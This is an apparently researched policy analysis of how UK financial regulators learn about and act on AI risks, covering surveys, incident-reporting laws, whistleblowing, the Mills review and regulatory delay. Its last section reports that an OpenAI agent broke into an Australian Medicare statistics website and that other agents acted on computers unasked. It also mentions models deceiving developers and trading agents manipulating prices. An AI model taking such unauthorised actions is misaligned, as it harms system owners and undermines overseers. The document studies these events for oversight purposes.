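The FCA gets its broadest information about AI from a survey it runs with the Bank of England, usually every two years. The latest edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full version, which included detailed questions about AI agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support human decisions.

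| What the agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% |
| Carry out actions within fixed rules | 46% |
| Act alone, except where certain actions need approval | 22% |
| Start and complete actions with little human involvement | 2% |

No more than 9% of firms expected to let agents execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers within the next year. This is useful advance warning, and it suggests that British financial firms will not hand such decisions to agents on a large scale soon. The figure doesn't cover agents that savers might use themselves.

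The 105 firms are equivalent to about 0.2% of those the FCA regulates, and the regulators presented the results as evidence about the participants, not as a comprehensive assessment. Firms that can complete a long questionnaire about AI are probably better than average at managing it. Even among these firms, only about half reported monitoring their systems continuously.

Two years between surveys is also a long time for a technology whose abilities can double within months. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) added questions on generative AI because generative AI had grown since the 2022 edition, so the first answers came about two years after ChatGPT launched. Old figures also remain in use between editions. For example, the government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* relied on the 2024 results while the next survey was under way.

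Firms also have limited knowledge of the AI systems they buy. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material in 2026, up from 35% in 2024. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on the survey, reports that only 24% of firms said they had a deep understanding of their suppliers' systems, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances. For many highly material systems, the regulator therefore learns what the supplier has told the firm.

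### Complaints

Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, told the MPs that the regulator also monitors complaints, social media and calls to its contact centre. These sources cover every firm, including the thousands that no supervisor visits, and can reveal problems nobody thought to ask about.

Complaints work best when the harm is obvious to the person who suffers it. A customer whose bank's chatbot gives her the wrong balance may complain the same day. If a model wrongly rejects her loan application, she may never learn that a model was involved, or that it rejected other people for the same bad reason. Mills expects this problem to get worse as agents make thousands of small decisions for each customer, because losses could build up before anyone notices them.

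The formal process adds more time, since a firm normally has eight weeks to answer a complaint before the customer can take it to the Financial Ombudsman. Harm outside the regulatory perimeter, where customers usually have no ombudsman to go to, is also less likely to appear in the complaints figures.

### AI Live Testing

In October 2025 the FCA began working with firms that were ready to put AI systems in front of customers. Its staff and a technical partner, Advai, help each firm decide how to evaluate the system, monitor it in use and manage the risks. The FCA lists NatWest, Monzo and Santander among the seven firms in the first group. Eight more, including Barclays, Experian and UBS, started in April 2026, according to FX News Group's *Barclays, Experian, Lloyds, and UBS chosen by FCA to live test* (2026).

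The FCA can see a fault at these firms before it reaches many customers, much earlier than complaints or surveys would reveal it. It can also share lessons before the trials end. In October 2026 it published examples of good and poor practice, based partly on the testing, in *AI in financial services* (2026). It plans a full evaluation for early 2027.

But Live Testing has had only 15 places, and Lloyds Banking Group's Scottish Widows took one in each round. Rusu said that the FCA accepts about 30% of applicants to its innovation services and chooses those with high-quality applications and a real benefit for the market. Those criteria suit a programme meant to help good products reach customers, but to find new hazards, the FCA would need to test the products that worry it most. Firms apply voluntarily, and a firm with a doubtful product has little reason to do so.

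### Why one firm's records don't reveal a shared fault

All these channels depend mainly on firms and their customers noticing something wrong, so they fail when many firms use the same model and its faults harm each one only slightly.

Suppose 100 lenders each receive 1,000 loan applications a month and wrongly refuse 5% of them, or about 50. All the lenders use one supplier's model, and an update raises the error rate to 5.5%. Each lender now wrongly refuses about 55 people a month. Chance typically moves that number by about seven, so no lender has reason to investigate. Across all 100 lenders, however, wrongful refusals rise from 5,000 to 5,500, while chance would typically move the total by only about 70. Anyone who had the combined figures could detect the fault within a month.

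Real figures would be harder to interpret, because a recession would also affect every lender at once. To separate the effect of the model from that of a recession, the regulator would have to compare lenders that use the model with lenders that don't, so it would need to know which lenders use which models. Mills warns that regulators may have limited information about how concentrated the supply of models is. If every lender used the same model, this comparison would be impossible.

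Mills attributes the wider problem to concentration, automation and complexity. Firms that rely on the same few suppliers share the same weaknesses, automated systems spread errors quickly, and complicated models hide problems as they build up. Mills concludes in the review that "none of it is visible firm by firm". Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told the MPs that the three largest suppliers' share of the AI models in use had almost doubled between 2022 and 2024, to about 45%.

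Hall also described how a shared model could cause a crisis even if the model itself was not faulty. If one trading model is better than the rest, firms that use it make money and the others stop trading. The market becomes more efficient until a shock forces all the remaining firms to sell together. Before the shock, a supervisor who visited any of them would find a profitable firm with a good model. Hall said the committee had to monitor this kind of concentration, although it was hard to do.

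Separate AI systems can also cause harm by reacting to each other. 凤凰网 describes a Wharton School simulation in which AI trading programs that never communicated could end up manipulating prices by responding to one another's trades. Since nobody had made an agreement, no firm's files would contain evidence of one.

The Bank of England is using scenario analysis and simulations to look for such effects, according to a letter from Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, that MPs published in April 2026. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the tests will focus on herding, where many traders make the same move at once. Unlike complaints data, a simulation can reveal a hazard before it harms anyone, but the result depends on how closely the simulated agents resemble the real ones.

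### The agentic supervisory model

Mills's sixth recommendation is that the FCA should use AI to watch the whole market continuously, under what the review calls an "agentic supervisory model". At present, a firm typically gathers evidence and sends it to a supervisor, who reads it and decides whether to ask for more. Under the proposal, AI agents at the FCA would sort the submissions, check them against the rules, draft follow-up questions and track unresolved issues. In time, they might exchange information directly with agents at the firms.

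Another set of tools would monitor many firms at once. One would search trading data from several markets for signs of abuse. Others would combine firms' data on complaints, prices and customer outcomes, or map which firms depend on the same model or data supplier. With these, the FCA could find the extra 500 wrongful refusals in the lending example. Mills would let the agents prepare actions for approval but leave decisions on intervention and enforcement to human supervisors.

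The proposal addresses the right weakness, and there is also a practical case for it. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (SME Finance Forum, 2026) describes an international study which found that the industry is rapidly outpacing regulators in adopting AI. But the proposed system would take time to build. Firms would have to supply structured data much more often than they do now, and Mills expects smaller ones to need simpler systems or longer to adapt. The review also recommends studying the data requirements more closely before the FCA commits to widespread communication between agents.

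Even a complete version would mainly watch firms the FCA already regulates, not the developers of general-purpose chatbots. Mills separately recommends a review of these chatbots within three to six months of July 2026, and continuing checks on how far consumers rely on them. The model could also repeat the problem it is meant to solve, because if the FCA's agents run on the same few AI models as the firms' agents, they may miss the same things.

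### Compulsory incident reports

Under Principle 11 of the FCA's rulebook, regulated firms must tell the FCA anything it would reasonably expect to be told. This includes serious AI failures, but the duty doesn't bind AI developers outside the FCA's remit. The EU, California and New York have instead written incident-reporting duties specifically for developers of frontier models.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". An official code of practice, which most leading developers have signed, sets specific deadlines. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, but its duties do not begin until 1 January 2027.

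| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury after theft of a model or loss of control over it; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Largely as in California |
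| Deadline | Under the code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for most other harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred |
| Who receives it | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
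| Published results | The Act does not require the AI Office to publish reports | First anonymised summary due from 1 January 2027 | None, as the duty has not begun |

How a law defines a reportable incident matters more than its reporting deadline. California's law treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital group's computers and copies a million patient records, but nobody is hurt. The developer would probably have to report this in the EU, because it infringes patients' data-protection rights. In California, the developer probably would not have to report it unless the losses were enormous or the agent had also deceived the developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

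A definition based on actual harm excludes most near misses, which a regulator needs to know about to act in time. American aviation has collected them since 1976 through a NASA scheme that lets pilots report dangerous situations in confidence, whether or not there was an accident.

A reporting deadline also starts only when the developer learns of the harm, so shortening it does not help the developer find out sooner. If a developer takes 60 days to notice that its agent has caused harm, the total lag is 75 days with a 15-day deadline and 63 days with a three-day deadline. Better monitoring inside the company would save far more time than a shorter deadline.

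Reports made under the three laws do not go to the FCA or any other British regulator. California's emergency office may share the reports it receives with other state bodies and the federal government, but a British supervisor would have to rely on cooperation between governments or wait for publication. As of December 2026, none of the laws had required any figures to be published, so it is too early to judge from official results whether they help regulators find hazards they would otherwise have missed.

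### Whistleblowers

An employee can reveal a danger that managers know about but have not reported, sometimes before it harms any customer. British law protects workers who disclose wrongdoing to certain regulators, including the FCA. Staff at an AI developer are in a weaker position, because Britain has no dedicated AI regulator to approach and few specific duties that the company could have broken.

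California's law protects employees of frontier developers who report a serious danger to the authorities, if their job involves working on the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers reports of lawbreaking. California also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. In the EU, the AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025, and the EU's general whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

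Whistleblowing is an unpredictable source of information because it depends on one person's willingness to risk their career. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements meant that former staff who criticised the company could lose shares they had already earned. Whistleblowers also can't report hazards that nobody in the company has noticed, including most of those that arise between firms.

### Government testing and voluntary disclosure

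AISI, the UK government's testing institute, can find a dangerous capability before a model is released, so its recognition lag can be negative when measured from release. It has worked largely through agreements with developers, so it sees what they agree to show it. Tests also show what a model can do, but not what millions of people will use it for or how thousands of copies will interact. AISI reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

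A finding by AISI shortens the delay in finance only if it reaches the financial regulators. In July 2026, the Mills review recommended that the FCA make sure it has "appropriate relationships" with AISI, especially over new capabilities that could affect fraud or cyber-attacks. It also proposed a joint plan for AI incidents that affect several firms, which would set out in advance who informs whom.

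Developers know more than anyone else about incidents inside their own companies. In 2026, several of them published accounts of misbehaving agents, sometimes months after the events. These accounts can be more detailed than the law requires, but developers choose what to include and when to publish, and a company that discloses incidents may attract worse publicity than one that stays silent. A regulator that judged developers by the number of incidents they disclosed would encourage them to disclose fewer.

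### False alarms

More channels bring in more reports, and most reports of a possible new hazard will turn out to be mistaken or trivial. Suppose a regulator receives 200 reports and only four describe a real new hazard. Its staff screen them quickly, flagging 80% of the real ones and 10% of the rest.

| | Real danger | No real danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 4 | 196 | 200 |
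| Flagged | 3.2 | 19.6 | 22.8 |
| Not flagged | 0.8 | 176.4 | 177.2 |

About 23 reports are flagged, and only 14% of those describe real dangers. The screening is fairly accurate, but real dangers are so rare that false alarms outnumber correct warnings by six to one. If an official acted forcefully on every flagged report, firms would soon stop taking the warnings seriously.

The screening is still worth doing. If a full investigation takes three working days, investigating the 23 takes 69 days, compared with 600 for all 200. But on average, nearly one of the four real dangers is among those set aside and never read again.

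A second, independent check of the same accuracy would cut the 23 to between four and five, of which 57% would be real. But it would also discard some of the real ones, leaving on average only about 2.6 of the original four. To reduce both kinds of error, a regulator needs better information, such as a firm's own logs or AISI's test results for the model concerned, and not just stricter checks.

Legal penalties for failing to report can make the problem worse. British banks commit a crime if they fail to report suspected money laundering. The Law Commission, which reviews the law in England and Wales, found in 2019 that this led banks to send many poor-quality reports to protect themselves. A vague definition of an AI incident combined with heavy fines would probably have the same effect.

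Continuous monitoring further increases the number of false alarms. If the FCA's agents checked 50,000 firms every month and wrongly flagged just 1% of the sound ones, supervisors would have to deal with about 500 false alarms a month. If 50 firms had a real problem and the agents caught 40 of them, only about 7% of the alarms would be genuine. Mills recognises part of this difficulty and advises the FCA to set its thresholds so that closer monitoring does not discourage reasonable risk-taking. But setting them too high would bring back the long recognition lag that monitoring is meant to shorten.

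## Why regulators who see a risk may still wait

After a warning passes screening, an official still has to decide how to respond. In the case of buy-now-pay-later credit, this decision lag was by far the longest of the three lags. Officials delay mostly for ordinary reasons. They want proof that will stand up to a challenge, share responsibility with other bodies, worry about locking in a bad rule, and face pressure to help the economy grow. Often no date or condition forces them to decide.

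### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) took deposits mainly from technology companies and their investors, and put much of the money into long-term bonds while interest rates were close to zero. Its assets grew from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. Such bonds lose value when rates rise. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year is worth about $80 per $100 of face value once new bonds pay 4%. A bank can ignore the loss if it holds the bond until it matures, but not if depositors want their money back sooner. About 94% of SVB's deposits were uninsured, so its customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble.

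In April 2023 Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published a review of what Fed staff had found and done while supervising Silicon Valley Bank (SVB).

| Date | What supervisors found or did |
|---|---|
| 2020 and 2021 | Examiners note weaknesses in how SVB manages interest-rate risk, but issue no formal finding |
| Late 2021 | Six formal findings on SVB's ability to meet withdrawals |
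| May 2022 | Three findings on its board, risk management and internal audit |
| Summer 2022 | Supervisors lower its management rating and start drafting an enforcement agreement |
| October 2022 | They raise interest-rate risk with senior managers |
| November 2022 | First formal finding on interest-rate risk |
| February 2023 | Staff brief the Fed's board in Washington on risks from rising rates, using SVB as an example |
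| 10 March 2023 | SVB fails, with the enforcement agreement unfinished |

On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), and the bank expected them to ask for another $100 billion the next day. By then SVB had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. It had breached its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In 2022 it dealt with a breach by changing its model's assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits, which lowered the measured risk without changing the actual risk.

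Barr concluded that supervisors had not fully grasped how vulnerable SVB was and had not done enough to make it fix the problems they did find. He described their approach as "focused on the continued accumulation of supporting evidence". No written policy required supervisors to reduce the burden on banks or to meet a higher standard of proof before reaching a conclusion, but staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to do both in the preceding years.

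That last part is the most disputed. Michelle Bowman, another member of the Fed's board, objected that a single governor had overseen the review and that it relied on a limited number of unattributed interviews. But the dates don't depend on those interviews, and at least 16 months passed between the findings on withdrawals and the failure.

A faster decision in 2022 might not have saved the bank. By the end of that year, its unrealised losses on the bonds it meant to hold to maturity were about $15 billion, nearly as much as its equity, and an order to sell them would have forced it to realise those losses. Acting in 2021 would have cost the bank less, but rates were still near zero then and the danger looked hypothetical.

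### How a standard of proof becomes a delay

Suppose a regulator initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a hazard is serious. Each month she receives evidence that is twice as likely if the hazard is serious as if it isn't, so the odds that it is serious double. Her estimate reaches 50% after two months, and passes 90% after six and 99% after nine. If she acts at 50%, she moves seven months sooner than if she waits for 99%.

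A high standard of evidence makes sense for a fine or a ban, since the accused firm has rights and a court may check the reasoning, but less sense for a data request or an extra inspection. Supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank seem to have applied a standard almost as high to steps that were only warnings.

Regulators are also blamed more readily for acting than for waiting. A firm that has to withdraw a product complains the same week and can often name the cost. Customers whom an early rule would have protected usually don't know it, and the official who did nothing may have left the job by the time the harm appears.

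### Divided mandates

The regulator that notices a problem may have no power to solve it. An AI failure in Britain can involve four regulators, whose roles Mills describes. The FCA supervises conduct; the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers; and separate regulators deal with data protection and competition.

If a chatbot outside the FCA's perimeter steers users towards unsuitable pension products, the FCA is the regulator most likely to understand the harm. But it may have to recommend that the Treasury bring the activity inside the perimeter, or ask the competition authority to use its own consumer powers. Each body can reasonably wait for another to act. Mills recommends that the FCA consider asking for some of these powers directly, which would remove a step.

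A single AI regulator could still be divided internally. At Silicon Valley Bank, one regulator had the power to act, but its staff still spent a long time trying to agree.

### Growth, and the fear of a bad rule

Since 2023 the FCA and the PRA have had a secondary legal objective to promote Britain's international competitiveness and growth. It ranks below their main objectives, so neither may sacrifice consumer protection for it. But an official who proposes a costly precaution now also has to justify its effect on competitiveness and growth. Ministers have also applied pressure more directly. In December 2024 they asked regulators for ideas to promote growth, and the next month they replaced the chair of the competition authority with a former head of Amazon's British business.

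Delaying AI adoption also has costs. Mills notes that British savers keep £300 billion in low-interest accounts. If AI agents moved that money to accounts paying one percentage point more, savers would earn an extra £3 billion a year. A regulator who blocked such agents because of a danger that never appeared would cost savers that money, and hardly anyone would notice.

Regulators also worry about getting stuck with the wrong rule. BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services*, a law firm's commentary, reports that in December 2025 the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, ruled out AI-specific rules because the technology changes "every three to six months". This is a strong argument against writing the features of today's models into a rulebook, but a weaker one against rules that don't depend on those features, such as a duty to report incidents or a power to suspend a product. The speed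 of change also makes waiting riskier, because at that rate the technology would change four to eight times during a two-year delay.

### "Under review"

The remaining cause is that nothing requires the wait to end. Suppose a hazard has a 3% chance of causing serious harm in any month, and officials meet every quarter to decide whether to act. Waiting until the next meeting carries a risk of about 9%, which may look acceptable if better evidence is on the way. If they make the same choice eight times in a row, the risk over the two years is 52%. Each postponement can be defensible even though nobody decided to wait two years or would have defended doing so.

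The earlier figures on American workplace safety suggest that deadlines help, and so does the British dispute over AI in finance.

### The Treasury Committee against the regulators

The House of Commons Treasury Committee opened an inquiry into AI in finance in February 2025. Officials from the Bank and the FCA appeared before it that October and argued that existing rules gave them "enough regulatory bite". In their view, the Consumer Duty already covered poor results for customers, and the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives answerable for parts of a firm's business, covered responsibility for AI.

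In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (20 January 2026), MPs on the Treasury Committee condemned a "wait-and-see" approach by the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA. They thought it exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. More than three-quarters of British financial firms were already using AI. The Committee was concerned about lending and insurance decisions that customers could not understand, unregulated financial advice from chatbots, fraud, and dependence on a few American technology companies. Its chair, Meg Hillier, said she was not confident that the financial system was prepared for a major AI incident.

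The Committee made three main demands. The FCA should publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and on what senior managers must understand about the systems they are responsible for. By the same date, the Treasury should designate the major AI and cloud providers as "critical third parties", which would put them under direct oversight by financial regulators. The Bank and the FCA should also run stress tests designed around AI, but the Committee set no date for these.

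Wiles reports in *Regulators reject AI "wait and see" criticism* that all three authorities rejected the charge in replies Parliament published on 16 April. They stressed that the existing framework already applied to AI and that they would intervene in proportion to the risk.

The Bank's reply, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), is the most detailed. It lists work going back to 2022, when the Bank and the FCA asked firms and others how their rules should apply to AI. In 2023 the Bank issued principles for managing the risks of banks' models, written to cover AI without naming it as a separate category. It also held round tables with banks and insurers, and a joint group of authorities and firms published two scenarios for AI-assisted cyber-attacks. Breeden reported that firms did not yet appear to be using advanced AI in ways that threatened the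 whole financial system, but that the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly".

The regulators had studied AI for years, which answers the accusation that they were idle, and the evidence they had in April did not point to an immediate crisis. But some of that evidence is less reassuring than it looks. Breeden mentioned that many respondents in 2022 saw no regulatory barriers to adopting AI safely. The Bank can learn from this whether its rules obstruct firms, but not whether they protect anyone.

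The Committee also complained more about a lack of commitment than a lack of effort. Breeden wrote that the Bank "will not hesitate to act when justified", but did not say what would justify action. Outsiders therefore can't tell in advance what would lead the Bank to act, or show afterwards that it waited too long.

In its reply to an inquiry, the FCA relied partly on future evidence. Regulation Tomorrow reports that the FCA pointed to the review Mills was then carrying out. When Mills finished in July, he recommended further reviews and monitoring. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* notes that the FCA's board would decide which recommendations to adopt and when. The inquiry, the review and the proposed further reviews were each sensible in themselves, but none required anyone to decide whether the rules should change.

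### What had followed by December 2026

| The Committee's demand | Deadline | Result by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance from the FCA | End of 2026 | Examples of good and poor practice in October, expectations for AI agents in November |
| Designation of major AI and cloud providers | End of 2026 | Four suppliers in July, five more in November |
| AI-specific stress tests | None | Scenario analysis, simulations and work on cyber tests |

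The FCA published its main guidance on 19 October. It covers the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and the ability to keep services running, according to a Latham & Watkins analysis in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). Firms had welcomed the FCA's refusal to write AI rules but had struggled to apply existing rules to new situations. Examples of good and poor practice help with that, and the FCA can revise them quickly. It updated the page on 1 December, six weeks after publication.

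In late November the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) added expectations for companies that offer AI agents, including technology providers and social media platforms. Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) reports that some products may need authorisation at launch, while others may become regulated as they change. By contrast, Regulation Tomorrow notes that the FCA's September observations on frontier AI and cyber-attacks contained no new rules, guidance or expectations.

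The regulators published final rules for the critical third parties regime in November 2024, but the Treasury made its first designations 20 months later, in July 2026. It designated the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and oversight began on 13 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*). In November 2026 it named five more suppliers, including BlackRock and Bloomberg (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

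Designation is meant to stop a supplier's failure or disruption from threatening confidence in the financial system. It is designed for events like a cloud outage that shuts down several banks' apps, but probably not for a model that runs perfectly and gives thousands of people bad pension advice. Mills suggests that the FCA consider asking for the power to cover more than systemic problems.

The Bank offered less on stress tests than the Committee had demanded. In a stress test, a regulator typically gives banks a common set of bad events and calculates whether each would survive. Breeden described work on how AI might affect the economy and markets, which would inform the Bank's wider stress testing. She also described simulations of AI traders and plans to include AI in tests of firms' cyber defences. It may be right to do this work first, since the Bank can't test firms against a scenario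 that nobody has worked out. But the Bank gave the Committee no date for a test in which individual firms could fail.

The authorities thus met at least part of both demands that had a deadline, but did only preparatory work on the one that had none. Three cases can't prove that deadlines caused the difference. The Treasury was already gathering evidence for designations, and an AI stress test is much harder to produce than a web page of examples.

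### The third recommendation of the Mills Review

Mills found the framework sound where people make decisions with AI's help, a qualification that press summaries tend to leave out. As firms let AI prepare and carry out decisions, he expects "material strain, and in some cases structural mismatch", because the framework's designers assumed that one person would make each decision and another would approve it.

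In his third recommendation, he advises the FCA to consider tracking how far firms have moved towards autonomous systems, clarifying how the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime apply to these systems, and expecting firms to show that their controls work. The FCA should then "assess when further adaptation may be required".

The recommendation gives no level of autonomy, number of firms or amount of harm at which the FCA would have to change a rule, or even publish its reasons for leaving the rule alone. It also sets no date for the assessment. Mills says elsewhere that certain frameworks will need adapting once systems approach full autonomy, the top of his five-level scale. But he doesn't say how to measure when they have come that close, and nobody has a duty to announce that firms have reached that point.

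Mills is firmer on the regulatory perimeter. He recommends a review of general-purpose chatbots that would end by January 2027, after which the FCA should choose between new guidance, a request to government and no change. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* treats this review as something the FCA will do, though Mills wrote only that it "should consider" one. He also proposes thresholds for intervening outside the perimeter, which would focus on "observed consumer harm, market distortion or regulatory arbitrage". The threshold for consumer harm would usually be met after some consumers had already lost money.

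There are good reasons to avoid a numerical threshold. Nobody has a settled measure of autonomy, a poorly chosen threshold could discourage useful products, and firms might design their systems to stay just below it. Mills was also advising a board that has to balance this work against its other work, and he warned against a "rush to write rules". These are reasons to avoid an automatic rule change, but they are much weaker objections to requiring the FCA to publish its assessment on a fixed date, which Mills could have recommended without measuring anything.

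### The promised AI bill

The British government has made a similar series of conditional commitments about the most powerful models. In February 2024 the Conservative government replied to the responses to its white paper. It accepted that every country would eventually need to legislate on AI "once understanding of risk has matured", and explained what would have to be true before it placed binding duties on developers:

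- existing safeguards were no longer adequate;
- ministers had identified measures that would reduce the risks in a targeted way;
- they were not sufficiently confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively;
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks;
- new law would not unduly dampen innovation and competition.

Each condition is reasonable, but together they are hard to satisfy. Suppose that legislation is needed, and that ministers have a 70% chance of recognising that any given condition holds. If the five judgments are independent, ministers will conclude that all five conditions hold only 17% of the time. The judgments would be linked, so the actual figure would be higher, but a longer list of conditions still makes it easier to find a reason to wait. The government also did not say who had to check the conditions, or by when.

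Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, the new government said it would seek to establish "appropriate legislation" but did not list an AI bill. In November Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said legislation within a year would make developers' voluntary agreements on testing legally binding. By mid-2025 ministers were planning a broader bill, also covering copyright, for a later session of Parliament.

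No such bill had appeared by December 2026. Ministers intend to seek international agreement first, so a bill also depends on other governments. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, has little reason to act quickly for Britain's benefit.

The government has meanwhile legislated on narrower matters, including intimate deepfakes and chatbots, and has proposed inspection powers that would apply directly to AI developers. With deepfakes and chatbots, ministers could point to harm that the public had already seen. A duty to prevent harm that has not yet happened has been much harder to pass.

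### How much evidence should come first

The *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" in both its 2025 and 2026 editions. Early measures may prove useless or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the case for patience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI will change society over decades, because organisations adopt new tools slowly even when the tools improve fast. That should leave time to observe and correct problems. They also think estimates of the chance of catastrophe are too unreliable to justify drastic measures, and that some of those measures would do damage. For example, restricting powerful models to a few companies would concentrate power and leave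 fewer people able to find and repair weaknesses. They prefer policies that help society withstand many kinds of shocks.

This account fits British banks well, since hardly any firms in the regulators' survey let agents work with little human involvement. It fits hacking and fraud less well, because criminals can adopt a new model without a compliance department's approval. Slow adoption by legitimate firms therefore gives the public little protection against these crimes.

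Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue the other side in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They object to a very high standard of proof, not to evidence itself, because they think such a standard systematically favours some risks over others. Researchers find it easier to document harms that are immediate and measurable than those that are diffuse or have no precedent. AI companies also control much of the relevant information and can choose what to release. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation for decades, and Casper and his colleagues fear the same could happen with AI.

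"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" proposes 15 goals for policies that would produce evidence, such as requiring developers to register and document their systems and report incidents. It argues that a government needs less proof to adopt rules about what a company must record or disclose than rules about what it may build, because recording and disclosure rules cost less and are easier to reverse.

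Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a hazard would do 100 units of harm. A strict licensing rule costs 30 units and prevents all of the harm, so it is worth having if the chance that the hazard is real exceeds 30%. A reporting duty costs 1 unit and prevents a tenth of the harm by helping the regulator react sooner, so it is worth having if the chance exceeds 10%. A government that is 20% sure the hazard is real should adopt the reporting duty now and wait on the licensing rule.

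*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of academics wrote at the state governor's request, argues that evidence of risk can include simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with earlier technologies, as well as observed harm. On that view, a regulator could act on a laboratory result showing that AI trading agents tend to sell together, without waiting for them to do so in a real market. But a simulation, unlike an observed crash, may show behaviour that wouldn't occur in a real market, and firms will contest its results.

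The two camps agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to reduce uncertainty by supporting research, monitoring how people use AI and collecting reports of incidents. The main remaining dispute is whether to impose costly limits before serious harm has occurred. Reasonable people will continue to disagree about that as long as they disagree about how fast the danger could arrive.

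Waiting for evidence makes sense only if someone is producing it. Britain has put off both kinds of rule for AI developers, so after another year of waiting, ministers might know little more than what the companies have chosen to tell them.

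## How existing law coped with AI agents in 2026

AI developers voluntarily disclosed in 2026 that their agents had acted on other people's computers in ways nobody had asked for. These incidents allow technology-neutral law to be tested on cases where the known damage was small. Supporters of such law would expect a statute against breaking into computers to work even when the intruder is an AI agent.

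### Australia and the Medicare breach

Australia chose to rely on existing law for AI, a policy close to Britain's, shortly before the best-documented incident. In September 2024 its government had proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, including testing and human oversight. The Productivity Commission, which advises on economic policy, recommended in August 2025 that ministers pause the proposal until they had checked existing law for gaps. The government dropped the guardrails in its National AI Plan of 2 December 2025. Ministers would instead rely on existing laws, which they considered largely technology-neutral, and leave enforcement to each sector's regulators. A new AI Safety Institute would test models and advise on gaps.

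Six and a half months later, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website that publishes figures on Australia's public health insurance. The government agency Services Australia runs the site. The agent was an internal model that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

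| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the vulnerability exists | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security officials learn of the breach | 92 |
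| 24 September | The government discloses the breach and publishes terms for a review | 97 |
| 10 November | The government accepts the review's 18 recommendations | 144 |

News of the breach took 92 days to reach the Prime Minister's office. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to find the breach and at least 29 more to report it, and the government took the other nine. The time OpenAI needed to find the breach is a problem for the argument that firms know their own systems best. OpenAI found it through a retrospective review spanning "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so it had the evidence for weeks without knowing what was in it.

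Official advice would not have closed this gap. On 24 July, five weeks after the breach, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, published guidance on AI agents. ASD (2026) told organisations to log what agents do, set up alerts for unauthorised behaviour and keep a way to stop the agents. The advice was sound but not binding, and the agency did not know that an agent had already broken into a government website.

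The nine-day delay was partly because OpenAI wrote to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. Staff found the message about 36 hours later in a daily sweep. Services Australia's *Report a cyber security system risk*, the policy behind the inbox, does not allow people to test the agency's systems and does not cover unlawful activity. It was meant for outsiders who notice a weakness, so a company whose agent had already exploited one had no obvious place to report it.

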